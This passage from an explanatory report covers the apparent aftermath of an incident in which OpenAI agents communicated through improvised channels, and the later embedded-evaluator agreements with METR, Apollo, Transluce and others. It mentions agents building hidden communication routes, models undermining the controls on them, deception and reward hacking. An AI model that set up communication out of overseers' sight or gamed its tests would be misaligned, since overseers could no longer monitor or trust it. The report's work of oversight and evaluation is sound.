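Wijk and colleagues therefore did much of the first part of METR's proposal and almost none of the second. Searching the training data would show how often OpenAI had rewarded agents for improvised communication. Retraining without those examples would test whether the rewards had caused the habit, much as the twin model does in the invented experiment.

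### The access that outsiders have gained since

Both companies later agreed to let independent researchers work inside them for longer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

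The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members have company laptops and use internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This would help readers judge what is missing, which is also difficult with the OpenAI investigation.

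On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

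Transluce has a narrower task. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

There is a strong case for having evaluators work inside a company during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The timeline supports this, since the first board began during training and the model behind most of the July activity was never meant for release.

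Critics think OpenAI has offered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September.

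Apollo's work on training and detectable reasoning could help with two of the gaps in the July evidence, but its four areas do not include rerunning the July tests with old messages wiped. OpenAI is best placed to rerun them because it has the internal research model and the records of its training. Outside researchers could run a rougher version now with a public model, a set of impossible tasks and their own package server.
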